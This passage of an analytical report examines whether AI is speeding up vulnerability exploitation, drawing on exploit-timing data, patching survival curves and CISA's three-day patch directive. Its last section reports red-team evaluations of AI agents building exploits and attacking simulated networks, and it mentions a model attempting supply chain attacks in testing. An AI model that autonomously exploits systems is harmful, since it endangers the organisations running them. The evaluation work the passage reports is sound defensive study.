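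Within that first month, some first exploitations shifted from the day of publication to the weeks after it. This might mean that attackers had fewer zero-days and made more use of patches and advisories, which an agent could help them do. It might also mean that CVE records appeared sooner. If a record that used to appear two days after the first attack now appears one day before it, the flaw moves from the top row to the next one even though the attacker's behavior hasn't changed.

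VulnCheck also groups flaws by when they were published. About 200 of those published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025 on the same half-yearly basis. This is probably the best measure in any of the series, because it tracks every flaw for roughly the same length of time and isn't distorted by old flaws or a few extreme cases. It shows no acceleration through June 2026, though the count for the latest half-year may still rise, since evidence of an attack often surfaces long afterward.

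### Slow years that nobody was watching

Exploitation looks slow in the early years of most series partly because few people were recording attacks. CISA's list opened in November 2021, and VulnCheck was founded that year. Jericho's main objection to the Zero Day Clock is that it starts in 2018, before either existed, and compares years with very different record-keeping.

Suppose vendors publish one flaw on 1 March of 2018, 2020 and 2024, and attackers exploit each flaw 10 days after its publication. Nobody records the first two attacks at the time. When a new catalog opens on 1 November 2021, its staff know that both older flaws have been exploited but not when, so they enter that day's date. The recorded times to exploitation are then 1,341, 610 and 10 days. This looks like a 99% fall, although the attackers were equally fast each time. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that real catalogs contain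 many dates entered this way.

The starting dates can also be too late, because a flaw may get its CVE number long after it becomes public. Jericho mentions a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983 and has a CVE number from 1999. Late records can make n-days look like zero-days, and Jericho suspects that this inflates the Clock's count of zero-days. The Clock lists 320 for 2024, while VulnDB lists 89.

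Jericho also found that the Zero Day Clock's website defined the interval in two ways, one ending at confirmed exploitation and the other when an exploit became available. Those dates can be very different. The site has also treated proof-of-concept code inconsistently. Jericho quotes a note that excludes such code from the calculation, but another page of the site lists public repositories of it among the sources for its exploit dates.

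VulnDB competes with the free sources that the Clock uses, so Jericho has an interest in the dispute. Jericho also concedes that, without the Clock's raw data, it is nearly impossible to prove the trend is an artifact. But the objections about dates don't depend on VulnDB being right, and they match what Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found independently.

The weakness matters most for the Clock's forecast. The site fits an exponential curve to the yearly medians:

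time-to-exploit = *a* × *e*^(−*b* × (year − 2018))

Here *a* is the fitted value for 2018 and *b* is the rate of decline. The site fits the curve by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. If the errors are measured in days or hours, a 10% error on a median of 800 days counts far more than a 100% error on a median of two days. The early years, which have the worst records, then largely determine the curve.

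According to Jericho, the Clock predicted an average interval of one minute in 2028. The Clock's own headline figures imply a date closer to 2036. If the interval fell exponentially from 2.3 years to 1.6 days over eight years, it halved about every eleven months, and it would take roughly another decade at that pace to reach one minute. Jericho still thinks language models could affect the interval, because some powerful exploits used to take weeks to write.

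Recent figures also depend on who tracks the flaws. VulnCheck links a large increase in exploited flaws since 2024 to three companies that assign CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins, which are small add-ons for websites. These companies greatly expanded that work, so the data now includes flaws that once would have had no number. Content management systems such as WordPress made up a third of VulnCheck's additions in the first half of 2026. Patchstack, one of the three companies, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 flaws, more than any other source, compared with 19 for CISA.

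### New flaws make attackers look faster

Any series that groups flaws by year of disclosure makes recent years look faster than they will turn out to be, because it can't yet include flaws that attackers will first exploit later. Suppose four flaws are disclosed each year, and attackers first exploit them after 5, 50, 500 and 1,000 days. Six months after disclosure, only the first two have been exploited, and the mean is 27.5 days. Once all four have been exploited, the mean is 389 days.

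Mandiant's series may have some of this problem. The averages of 63 and 32 days each came from two years of disclosures, while the average of 5 days came from one year. Flaws disclosed early in a two-year sample have more time for a late first attack to be recorded, which raises the average.

VulnCheck's median avoids this fault because it covers all flaws newly added in a period, whatever their age, but it has another fault when the number of new flaws surges. Suppose that for every 10,000 flaws published in a year, attackers always exploit 50 in the same year, 20 days after publication, and another 60 in the following year, 300 days after publication. Then suppose that vendors start publishing twice as many flaws in the second year.

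| Year | Flaws published | Exploited at 20 days | Exploited at 300 days | Median time | Exploited flaws as a share of new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50 | 60 | 300 days | 1.1% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 100 | 60 | 20 days | 0.8% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 100 | 120 | 300 days | 1.1% |

The median falls from 300 to 20 days in year 2 and returns to 300 in year 3, even though nothing about the attackers has changed. It falls because newer flaws outnumber older ones until the larger batch has aged.

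VulnCheck counted 45% more new CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, so this effect may explain some of the fall from 120 to 80 days. But in the example, the number of flaws exploited early doubles along with disclosures, while in VulnCheck's data it stayed at about 200. The extra flaws of 2026 were therefore less likely than usual to be exploited quickly. Perhaps many of them were unattractive to attackers, or attackers already had as many new flaws as they could use.

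### How many flaws attackers use

By VulnCheck's count, newly exploited flaws fell from a peak of 2.7% of new CVEs in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Agents should raise this share if a shortage of skilled labor has been holding attackers back. The number of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was 10% higher than in the previous half-year, but disclosures grew much faster. Any surge in disclosures also lowers the share for a while, because it raises the number of new CVEs immediately, while many of the newly exploited flaws were disclosed earlier. VulnCheck says it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up.

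By contrast, Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that the number of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 7 in 2022 to 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025, and that their share of disclosures rose from less than 0.1% to 0.8%. "Severe" here means a score of at least 7 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale.

The figure for 2022 seems too low. Rapid7 (2023) examined 50 of the most notable flaws and attacks of 2022 and found that attackers had exploited 56% of the flaws within seven days of disclosure. That is about 28 flaws, four times the total later reported for the whole year. The definitions may differ, but most of the twentyfold rise since 2022 probably comes from better tracking. The doubling between 2024 and 2025 is more credible because several organizations were keeping lists by then.

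Google's figures are the best evidence that attackers became more active in 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that Google's threat analysts recorded 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. The comparison should, if anything, understate the rise, because attackers have had less time to exploit the 2026 flaws.

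The number of zero-days rose by more than a third, from an average of 8 a month to 11, though Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, calls the increase marginal. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, so if Google's 127 exploited flaws include all of them, 37 were n-days, or about 3 a month. For 2026, 11 zero-days a month leaves about 53 n-days in eight months, or between 6 and 7 a month, roughly double the 2025 rate. By this calculation, n-days account for around half of the growth, though Google's analysts attribute most of it to them.

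Google also rates the risk of each flaw in this data. The number of exploited flaws it rated "High Risk" rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Other exploited flaws stayed at about 8 a month, with 99 in 2025 and 66 in the first eight months of 2026, so all of the growth was in the high-risk group. According to Kelli Vanderlee, one of the analysts, attackers can exploit these high-risk flaws reliably and usually on a wide scale, so the increase may matter more than it appears to from the totals.

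The growth in Google's count doesn't necessarily mean that a given flaw became more dangerous to leave unpatched. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and attackers had exploited 0.23% of the year's flaws (one in 431). These figures imply an average of about 7,600 disclosures a month. VulnCheck's ratios imply about 4,000 a month in the second half of 2025, which would put Google's exploited share for that year at roughly 0.26%. This comparison is only approximate because it mixes two firms' data, but it suggests that exploitation grew no faster than disclosure, and perhaps a little slower.

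Google and VulnCheck can both be right about 2026. VulnCheck's data stop in June, while Google's include July and August, when disclosures passed 10,000 a month. VulnCheck's list also includes many website plugins, so a sharp rise in attacks on a few dozen important products could go unnoticed in its overall figures.

Other counts differ even more. Recorded Future, an intelligence firm, listed 73 flaws, some of them disclosed in earlier years, for August 2026 alone, 14% fewer than in July. When Jericho compared the lists, VulnDB had 6,810 exploited flaws in total, VulnCheck had 4,621 and CISA had 1,536. Disclosure counts also change over time. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found that later changes to CVE entries had raised an earlier monthly high for severe flaws from roughly 440 to roughly 490. Comparing a newly published month with an old, fully revised one may therefore understate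 the growth in disclosures.

### How much of the trend comes from AI

Mandiant's average fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, from 63 to −7. Of that drop, 58 days came by 2023, two years before the events that convinced Adkins and colleagues that agents had become capable hackers. The decline also slowed as models improved, from 27 days between 2021–22 and 2023 to about 6 days a year afterwards. If AI agents were the main cause, the average should have fallen less before 2023 and faster afterwards.

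Fast exploitation was common before AI agents could have caused it. In Rapid7's sample of notable flaws from 2022, the median time to exploitation was one day. The flaws that Metrick and colleagues studied included two that attackers exploited within hours of a patch in 2018. Public exploit code could also appear quickly. In an older analysis of 11,079 public exploits with CVE numbers, Unit 42, a research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found that 14% had appeared before the patch and another 23% within a week of it.

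Mandiant doesn't attribute its figures to AI. Kutscher writes that criminals and spies were already using language models in 2025, but that Mandiant does not consider that the year when "breaches were the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organizational failures.

It is more plausible that AI contributed in 2026, because agents had become much better and n-day exploitation rose in Google's data, as one would expect if agents helped attackers turn patches into exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) introduces its findings by claiming that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The analysts are more cautious about the mechanism, writing that "it is possible" attackers find it easier to use AI to study patches and exploit n-days (quoted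 in Greig's *Google*, 2026, an article for The Record). Rapid7's *New Report* (2026) is less careful and says that attackers are using AI-assisted tools to shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation.

None of these series records whether an attacker used AI. An exploit written by an agent can look the same as one written by a person, and investigators usually find only the result. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes one exception, an AI framework that Google and Mandiant caught exploiting patched flaws without human input. That case shows that attackers can use agents this way, but not how many of Google's 141 exploited flaws involved one.

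AI could also have raised the number of exploited flaws without any attacker using it. When researchers use AI to find more flaws, vendors release more patches, and attackers can learn from each patch where a flaw is. If attackers then exploit the same share of new flaws by the same methods, the number exploited rises. Google's figures fit this explanation about as well as they fit the explanation that attackers have become faster. Epoch AI thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the surge in disclosures, and that more people may also have been looking for flaws.

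Comparing flaws that are easy to exploit with those that are difficult could help separate the two explanations. Some exploits take an hour to write once the patch is public, while others used to take a specialist several weeks. Agents can save much more time on the difficult ones. If attackers are using agents widely, the share of difficult flaws exploited within, say, 30 days of the patch should rise quickly, while the share for easy flaws should change little. If the only cause is the larger number of disclosures, both shares should stay about the same while the totals grow.

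Patrick Garrity, the researcher behind VulnCheck's figures, says as a signatory of the Zero Day Clock that exploitation continues to accelerate. In VulnCheck's half-year analysis, Garrity calls the effect of AI on exploitation "real but modest" and the warnings about it overhyped relative to the evidence. Both statements can be true if attackers were already getting faster for other reasons, as most of the data from before 2026 suggest.

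## How fast and how completely patches are applied

An early exploit is more useful to an attacker when more systems are still unpatched, so patching data matters as much as exploit dates. Patching data is also more reliable in one way, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing an attack. It comes from security scanners, which repeatedly check the same machines for known flaws. The largest recent collection ends in October 2025, before the strongest AI agents appeared, so it mainly describes the defenses those agents first faced.

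### Why the average repair time misleads

Many security teams track the mean time to remediate (MTTR), the average number of days between finding a flaw on a machine and closing the repair ticket. Jay Jacobs of the research firm Cyentia argues in *Why your MTTR is Probably Bogus* (2023) that this average is usually unreliable. The usual calculation leaves out every ticket that is still open, so the slowest repairs are the most likely to be missing.

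Suppose a company has ten servers with the same flaw. It patches six, on days 2, 4, 6, 9, 14 and 25. A seventh disappears from the scans after day 10, still unpatched, and the other three are still unpatched on day 90. The average time to patch, counting only the six patched servers, is 10 days.

A survival curve uses all ten servers. Whenever the company patches one, the share still open changes as follows:

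new share = old share × (1 − servers patched that day / open servers still being scanned)

| Day | What happens | Open servers being scanned beforehand | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One patched | 10 | 90% |
| 4 | One patched | 9 | 80% |
| 6 | One patched | 8 | 70% |
| 9 | One patched | 7 | 60% |
| 10 | One disappears from the scans | 6 | 60% |
| 14 | One patched | 5 | 48% |
| 25 | One patched | 4 | 36% |
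| 90 | Three still unpatched | 3 | 36% |

A server that disappears after day 10 counts as open until then and is dropped from the calculation afterward, because nobody knows what happened to it. The result is a Kaplan-Meier curve, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The curve gives a patch half-life of 14 days, with more than a third of the servers still open after three months.

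The average over closed tickets can improve when the company patches fewer servers and worsen when it patches more. If it had never patched the server that took 25 days, its average would have been 7 days instead of 10. If it patched the last three servers on day 100, its average would rise to 40 days.

Jacobs shows the same problem in 1,000 tickets based on real data, 250 of them still open. The closed tickets took a mean of 70 days and a median of 20 to close. On the survival curve, about 36% of tickets are still open after three months. The curve never reaches zero because the ticket with the longest history is still open, so the true mean can't be calculated.

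### The record up to October 2025

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days, while the share of flaws fully patched fell from 38% to 26%. The median organization had 16 of these flaws to patch, up from 11.

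Organizations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws, so the 43-day median probably covers only those they fixed. If so, it has the fault Jacobs describes and underestimates the median for all the flaws.

The security firm Qualys gave Verizon a survival curve based on just over a billion records. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) contains the full version. Each record is one flaw on one machine, so a flaw on 400 laptops produces 400 records. The curve measures time from when CISA adds the flaw to its list, and each yearly period ends in October.

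| Days after CISA's listing | Still open, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 62% | 71% | 60% | 68% |
| 28 | 45% | 35% | 27% | 35% |
| 91 | 32% | 19% | 15% | 21% |
| 182 | 26% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| 364 | 18% | 7% | 5% | 9% |

Four weeks after CISA listed a vulnerability, organizations had patched more in 2023 than in 2022, and more still in 2024. In 2025, patching fell back to about the 2023 level. Interpolating between the data points gives a patching half-life of roughly 12 days in 2024 and 17 days in 2025. Qualys advises caution with the 2022 figures because CISA's list was new and organizations were still learning to use it.

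The half-life is a poor guide to how many records stay open for months. In 2025, 21% were still open after 91 days. If the number had kept halving every 17 days, only about 2% would have been left. Most organizations evidently have some machines that they patch quickly and others that they patch very slowly or never.

These figures also make patching look faster than it would if measured from the patch's release. CISA lists a flaw only after evidence of exploitation, and by then a patch is often already available. Qualys counts any flaw patched before its listing as closed on day 0, as happened in 12% of the 2025 records.

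The later points on the 2025 curve are less certain because Qualys published them in May 2026, when some of the flaws had been on CISA's list for only about seven months. Qualys says short observation can make the end of the curve look slightly better than it should, but its counts suggest that the end looks worse than it should. About 47.3 million records were open at "day 364", almost the same as the 47.1 million open when observation ended. For 2024, 15.1 million were open at day 364 and 10.7 million when observation ended. The most likely explanation is that many of the 2025 records counted as open after a year were less than a year old, and their owners may still have patched them within the year. Qualys's claim that the backlog has "hardened" at 9% is therefore weak.

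Qualys gives a second set of figures, for calendar year 2025, in which 63% of critical flaws on CISA's list were still open after a week and 12% after 90 days. It attributes the differences between its two analyses to their different reporting periods. But a two-month shift seems unlikely to explain the gap between 21% and 12% at 90 days, so a reasonable estimate for the share still open by then is between 12% and 21%.

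### Slower work or more of it

Qualys argues that patching worsened in 2025 because organizations had more to patch, not because they worked more slowly (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Qualys's records for flaws on CISA's list grew by 78% in a year, from 296 million to 527 million, while the median time from detection to repair stayed at 9 days.

The 9-day median, which is counted from detection, can't support that conclusion by itself because it covers only closed records. If organizations had kept patching the easy machines at the old pace and given up on the difficult ones, the median would have stayed the same or fallen. The median time from CISA's listing to closure rose from 10 to 13 days.

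The number of completed repairs is better evidence. Organizations in the Qualys data closed 480 million records in the 2025 period, 68% more than the year before. Some of the increase may come from Qualys having more customers, though it says their number grew only modestly. One software update can also close several records, so the amount of work may not have grown by the same percentage.

Verizon's figures suggest the same thing and are less sensitive to the number of customers. Fully fixing 38% of 11 flaws and fully fixing 26% of 16 both come to about 4.2 flaws. This calculation is rough because it multiplies an overall share by the count for a median organization, but it suggests that the typical organization completed about as many repairs as before and had five more flaws left to fix. The rise from 32 to 43 days suggests that each repair also took longer, perhaps because the same staff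 had more flaws to handle.

Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, according to Help Net Security. Abbasi reports that Verizon also suggests first-week patching may be close to a "speed of light", the fastest pace possible when patching depends on human decisions. In all four years, between 60% and 71% of the records were still open a week after CISA's listing. That range is narrow, but four years of data can't establish a limit. Qualys also has a commercial reason to say that manual patching has reached one, because it sells software that automates the work.

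AI could therefore hurt defenders even without helping attackers, because organizations have more patches to install if vendors use it to find and disclose more flaws. The effect on safety depends on how many of the extra flaws attackers use. A company may be no worse off for leaving 500 obscure flaws unpatched, but five more on CISA's list of exploited flaws are a real problem. The extra work in the Verizon data came from exploited flaws, but it preceded the surge in AI-assisted discovery. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) acknowledges that the data predate the latest frontier models.

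### Laptops, servers and equipment that rarely gets updates

Repair times vary widely by type of machine, which a single curve for all machines hides. Qualys compared how long organizations took to repair 52 flaws for which it knew the date of the first attack. The median was consistently under 14 days for laptops, desktop computers and the programs on them, but often several months for servers and network equipment. The sample probably favors well-known flaws, because those are investigated most.

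| Flaw | Where it is | Median days to repair | Mean days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpoolFool | Windows printing service | 13 | 62 |
| Spring4Shell | Toolkit for business applications | 49 | 266 |
| Veeam credentials flaw | Backup software | 116 | 196 |
| WebLogic | Application server | 125 | 242 |
| Cisco IOS XE | Network equipment | 232 | 263 |
| ActiveMQ | Software that passes messages between programs | 530 | 459 |

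The difference arises because laptops usually install updates automatically, and a restart inconveniences one person. Somebody has to schedule an update to a router or application server, and the restart may interrupt work for a whole company. Jacobs similarly compared how quickly customers install different vendors' patches and found Google and Microsoft near the top, pointing out that Chrome and Windows update themselves by default. Customers of SAP, whose software runs companies' accounts and supply chains, were much slower.

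Even on laptops, where median patching times are short, some machines stay vulnerable for much longer. Follina was a flaw in a Windows support tool that attackers could exploit with a Word document. In the average organization that Qualys studied, 57% of the affected machines were still vulnerable after 14 days, and about 4% after a year.

Laptops are so numerous that they can also dominate a count of machines. Suppose a company has 900 laptops and 100 servers, and patches 95% of the laptops and 20% of the servers. It has patched 87.5% of its machines, but four out of five servers are still open to an attacker. This may help explain why *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), from Tenable, another security firm, shows much worse patching than the Qualys curve. Tenable grouped flaws on CISA's list by type of product and found that in nearly every group, more than half of the affected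 machines were unpatched. The worst group was tools for software developers, followed by software for running virtual machines and for managing computers remotely.

Qualys has no separate figures for phones, browsers, cloud services or industrial equipment, but the way each gets its updates suggests how quickly it is patched. A browser downloads its own update and needs only a restart. Phones can do the same, although many Android owners have to wait for the manufacturer to adapt the patch. The operator of a cloud service can fix it for every customer at once, without customers having to install anything.

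Industrial controllers are among the slowest devices to be patched, because patching one may mean stopping a production line. If the manufacturer no longer supports a device, it stays vulnerable until the owner replaces it, unless the manufacturer makes an exception and releases a patch. Faster patching can't help that owner, who until then can only disconnect the device or block attacks before they reach it.

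Qualys also found that for 88% of the 52 flaws, the average organization finished patching after the first known attack. In 29 cases, attackers had struck before disclosure or on the same day, so no customer could have patched in time. Of the other 23 flaws, the average organization patched about 17 too late to beat the first attack. But this measure compares an average organization with the first victim anywhere in the world. A company that patches on day 30 is unharmed if attackers strike somebody else on day 5 and don't reach it until day 40.

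### WannaCry and the machines left behind

Attackers can do great damage without being fast. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows file sharing on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a working exploit for it. WannaCry, which used that exploit, began spreading on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. Because WannaCry spread by itself, it had plenty of targets even if only a small share of machines were still vulnerable.

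Organizations might not do much better today. On the 2025 Qualys curve, about 27% of records would still be open 59 days after a listing, compared with about 34% a month earlier. An attacker who arrived at that earlier point would therefore find only about a quarter more targets. For an attack like WannaCry, reducing the number of machines that stay unpatched for months matters more than speeding up the first patches by a few days.

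Some of the machines WannaCry infected ran Windows versions that Microsoft no longer supported. Microsoft had ended support for Windows XP in 2014 and released a patch to all XP users only after WannaCry began to spread.

Qualys tries to measure the effect of slow patching by adding up the days each machine stays vulnerable. An average organization had about 400 machines with the Follina flaw, for a total of roughly 33,000 machine-days of exposure. About 36% of that exposure came in the month before disclosure, when attackers were already using the flaw. The first 23 days of patching accounted for 19%, and the months after that for 44%. By this measure, if the teams that already finish within three weeks patched instantly, exposure would fall by less than a fifth.

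The measure treats every day as equally dangerous, which is probably wrong. The early days should count for far more if most attacks come in the first two weeks, but later days should count for more if attackers keep using an exploit for years, as several ransomware groups did with Follina. AI could make those later days more dangerous by reducing the effort needed to keep trying old exploits against obscure machines, but the Qualys data can't show whether it does.

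Some unpatched machines can't be exploited, for example because a firewall blocks the attack or the vulnerable feature is turned off. Survival curves count these machines as open, so they overstate how many an attacker could break into.

### What holds a patch up

Before installing a patch, an organization has to know it has the affected software, find out who is responsible for the machine, and decide how urgent the patch is. Then it tests the patch, gets approval and waits for a time when it can restart the system. Qualys blames the slowest repairs on forgotten servers, unclear ownership, old systems and rules that allow changes only at certain times, but doesn't measure how much delay each one causes.

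Its figures give some idea of how long organizations take to notice a flaw on their machines. Repairs completed in the 2025 period took an average of 36.5 days from CISA's listing and 23.6 days from when a scanner first detected the flaw. If both averages cover the same repairs, scanners first detected the flaw about 13 days after the listing on average, compared with roughly 6 days the year before. A better inventory could remove some of that delay but not all of it, because some of the machines may have been new ones set up with old software after the listing.

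An agent could plausibly help with much of the preparation. It could compare software inventories with new advisories, search old records for a machine's owner, run tests on a copy of the system, and write a temporary rule that blocks the attack. It can't overcome a hospital's reluctance to restart its patient records system in the middle of the day, or install a patch that the vendor hasn't written. Agents could write missing patches themselves, but those patches would still need testing and approval.

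Faster preparation may also make no difference to the installation date. Suppose a company restarts its payment servers only on the first day of each month, and a patch comes out on 2 June. If the staff need 20 days to prepare, they install it on 1 July, and an agent that cuts the preparation to 10 days doesn't change that date. If they need 35 days, however, halving the preparation moves the installation from 1 August to 1 July. The benefit depends on how often the owner allows a restart as well as on how good the agent is.

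The measured evidence that automation speeds up patching comes from ordinary update software, not from AI. Laptops with automatic updates are patched in days or weeks, while many servers wait for months. That comparison exaggerates what automation would do for servers, because a bad laptop update harms one person and the repair can often wait until the next morning. Qualys recommends letting AI agents confirm which flaws are exploitable and start the repairs. Its billion records don't show how much time agents save, because it doesn't compare repair times at organizations that use agents this way with those at similar organizations that don't.

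Some organizations patch flaws before CISA lists them. In the 2025 period, they closed 64 million records before the listing, 30% more than the year before, but these early repairs fell from 17% to 12% of all records. That drop accounts for more than half of the worsening on day 7, because a larger share of records was still open when CISA listed the flaw and the count of days began.

### CISA's three-day deadline

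The US government has responded by asking agencies to patch a few flaws much faster and many others later. Under its 2021 directive, CISA generally gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to patch a newly listed flaw, wherever it was. The June 2026 directive that replaces it, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), sets deadlines according to four questions:

- Can someone reach the machine from the public internet?
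- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give the attacker total or only partial control?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every CVE, so agencies have to determine only whether the machine is exposed. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes the resulting deadlines, of which these are examples:

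| Exposed to the internet | On CISA's list | Can be automated | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for a past break-in |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade |

An agency's patching deadline can change while the work is under way. Taking a machine off the public internet can extend it, and a new entry on CISA's list can shorten it. Weekends count toward the deadline, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026).

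Accounts differ on which flaws fall into the three-day category. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that it covers flaws with at least three of the four risk factors, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Tenable includes any flaw on CISA's list that gives total control, even if the flaw is on an internal machine and the attack can't be automated. Such a flaw would have only two of the four factors.

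CISA found that about 1% of vulnerabilities needed a patch within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. At those rates, an agency with 100,000 open vulnerability records would have about 1,000 to fix within three days and could put off more than 60,000. According to Tenable, the percentages come from an initial analysis at one large agency, so they may not hold for others.

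Butera justified the short deadline by saying that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks to patch systems that can be autonomously exploited". He expects agencies to meet the deadline, and said CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours for that reason. But *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It adds that agencies may lack reliable information about whether an attack can be automated, and that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch or that attackers use before CISA lists them.

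In the Qualys data, 68% of records were still open a week after listing in 2025, which gives some reason to doubt that agencies can meet a three-day deadline. That figure covers every flaw on CISA's list, however, and agencies can now concentrate on the 1% of flaws that have the three-day deadline. A more serious problem is that these are likely to include flaws in firewalls, gateways and other internet-facing equipment that organizations have found hard to update, so fixing them in three days could be harder than fixing the average flaw in two weeks.

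There is no compliance record yet, because agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines. The earlier directive offers little guidance. It required agencies to report progress but did not penalize missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek. CISA set a similarly short deadline in October 2026, when attackers were exploiting critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported on 27 October that agencies had until that Thursday to install the patches. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

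Companies that sell cloud services to the government face a clearer penalty. FedRAMP, the program that certifies those services, has moved the start of its patching rules from June 2027 to 7 December 2026 to match the directive. FedRAMP (2026) says it will revoke the certification of any service that still doesn't follow them after 7 March 2027. It also considers monthly scans insufficient, though most older certified services rely on them. A flaw that appears the day after such a scan can go unnoticed for a month, ten times as long as the shortest deadline.

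FedRAMP's rules require providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. In some cases, a provider can block the attack or take the vulnerable part off the internet instead of patching it immediately. That is probably the most realistic way to protect systems that can't restart within three days, but those systems would still count as unpatched in a survival curve.

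## Controlled tests of AI agents that attack

A three-day patching deadline helps most if attackers usually need more than three days to build an exploit, and difficult exploits used to take skilled people weeks. In 2017 the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and found that developers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw. They had no patch or advisory to guide them, so a comparable n-day exploit would probably have taken less time. The median also leaves out any flaws the developers gave up on, because RAND's sample includes only finished exploits.

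Researchers now test AI agents by having them attack a vulnerable program or a whole simulated network. In these tests, unlike in most real attacks, it is certain that an agent did the work. But the researchers choose the target, the hints and the budget, and each choice can change the score a great deal.

### Exploits for disclosed flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 disclosed flaws. When given the CVE description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13 in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it had to find the flaws itself and exploited only one. A single attempt with the description succeeded 40% of the time and cost about $3.50, so a working exploit cost about $9.

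A year later, agents scored much lower on two larger benchmarks. CVE-Bench consists of 40 critical flaws in web applications, and the best agent exploited 13% of them. CyberGym has 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent gets the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. In the first published results, the best agent did this for about 12% of the flaws. The models had improved since 2024, so the scores most likely fell because the new flaws were harder.

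Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post for the security firm Socket, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, another public benchmark. ExploitBench therefore can't measure any further progress. The model also found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems without human help, so agents no longer depend on somebody else's description of a vulnerability.

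An input that crashes a program is much less useful to an attacker than a full exploit, which runs code of the attacker's choosing on the target. In July 2026 two government bodies that test AI models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured full exploits separately from crashes in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Leading US models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, according to The Decoder, a news site. Two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, produced none.

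The agents' score of 20 out of 41 includes their failures, while RAND's median covers only exploits that its specialists finished, so comparing the two can't show whether people or agents succeed more often.

The security firm Irregular tests agents on real software and hardware in a set of challenges called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July.

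| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are not a very good guide to what agents find difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard than on medium ones. This may be because each group contains only a few challenges, or because people and agents struggle with different things. GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is more convincing, because it appears at every level except the highest. GPT-6 Astra scored zero at that level, so its perfect score on ExploitBench does not mean it can solve every challenge.

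Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on longer attack scenarios, where its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This average does not show how much an attacker would gain by retrying. If every scenario had a 59% chance of success, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time. If the agent instead always succeeded in 59% of the scenarios and never in the others, retrying would not help. On a set of shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once, a measure more relevant than the average success rate for an attacker who can practice on a copy of the target.

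### Taking over a simulated network

An exploit usually gives an attacker one machine, and the attacker then has to get from there to the machines that matter. AISI tests agents on this step using cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The Last Ones, the first of these ranges to attract wide attention, has about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take over all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

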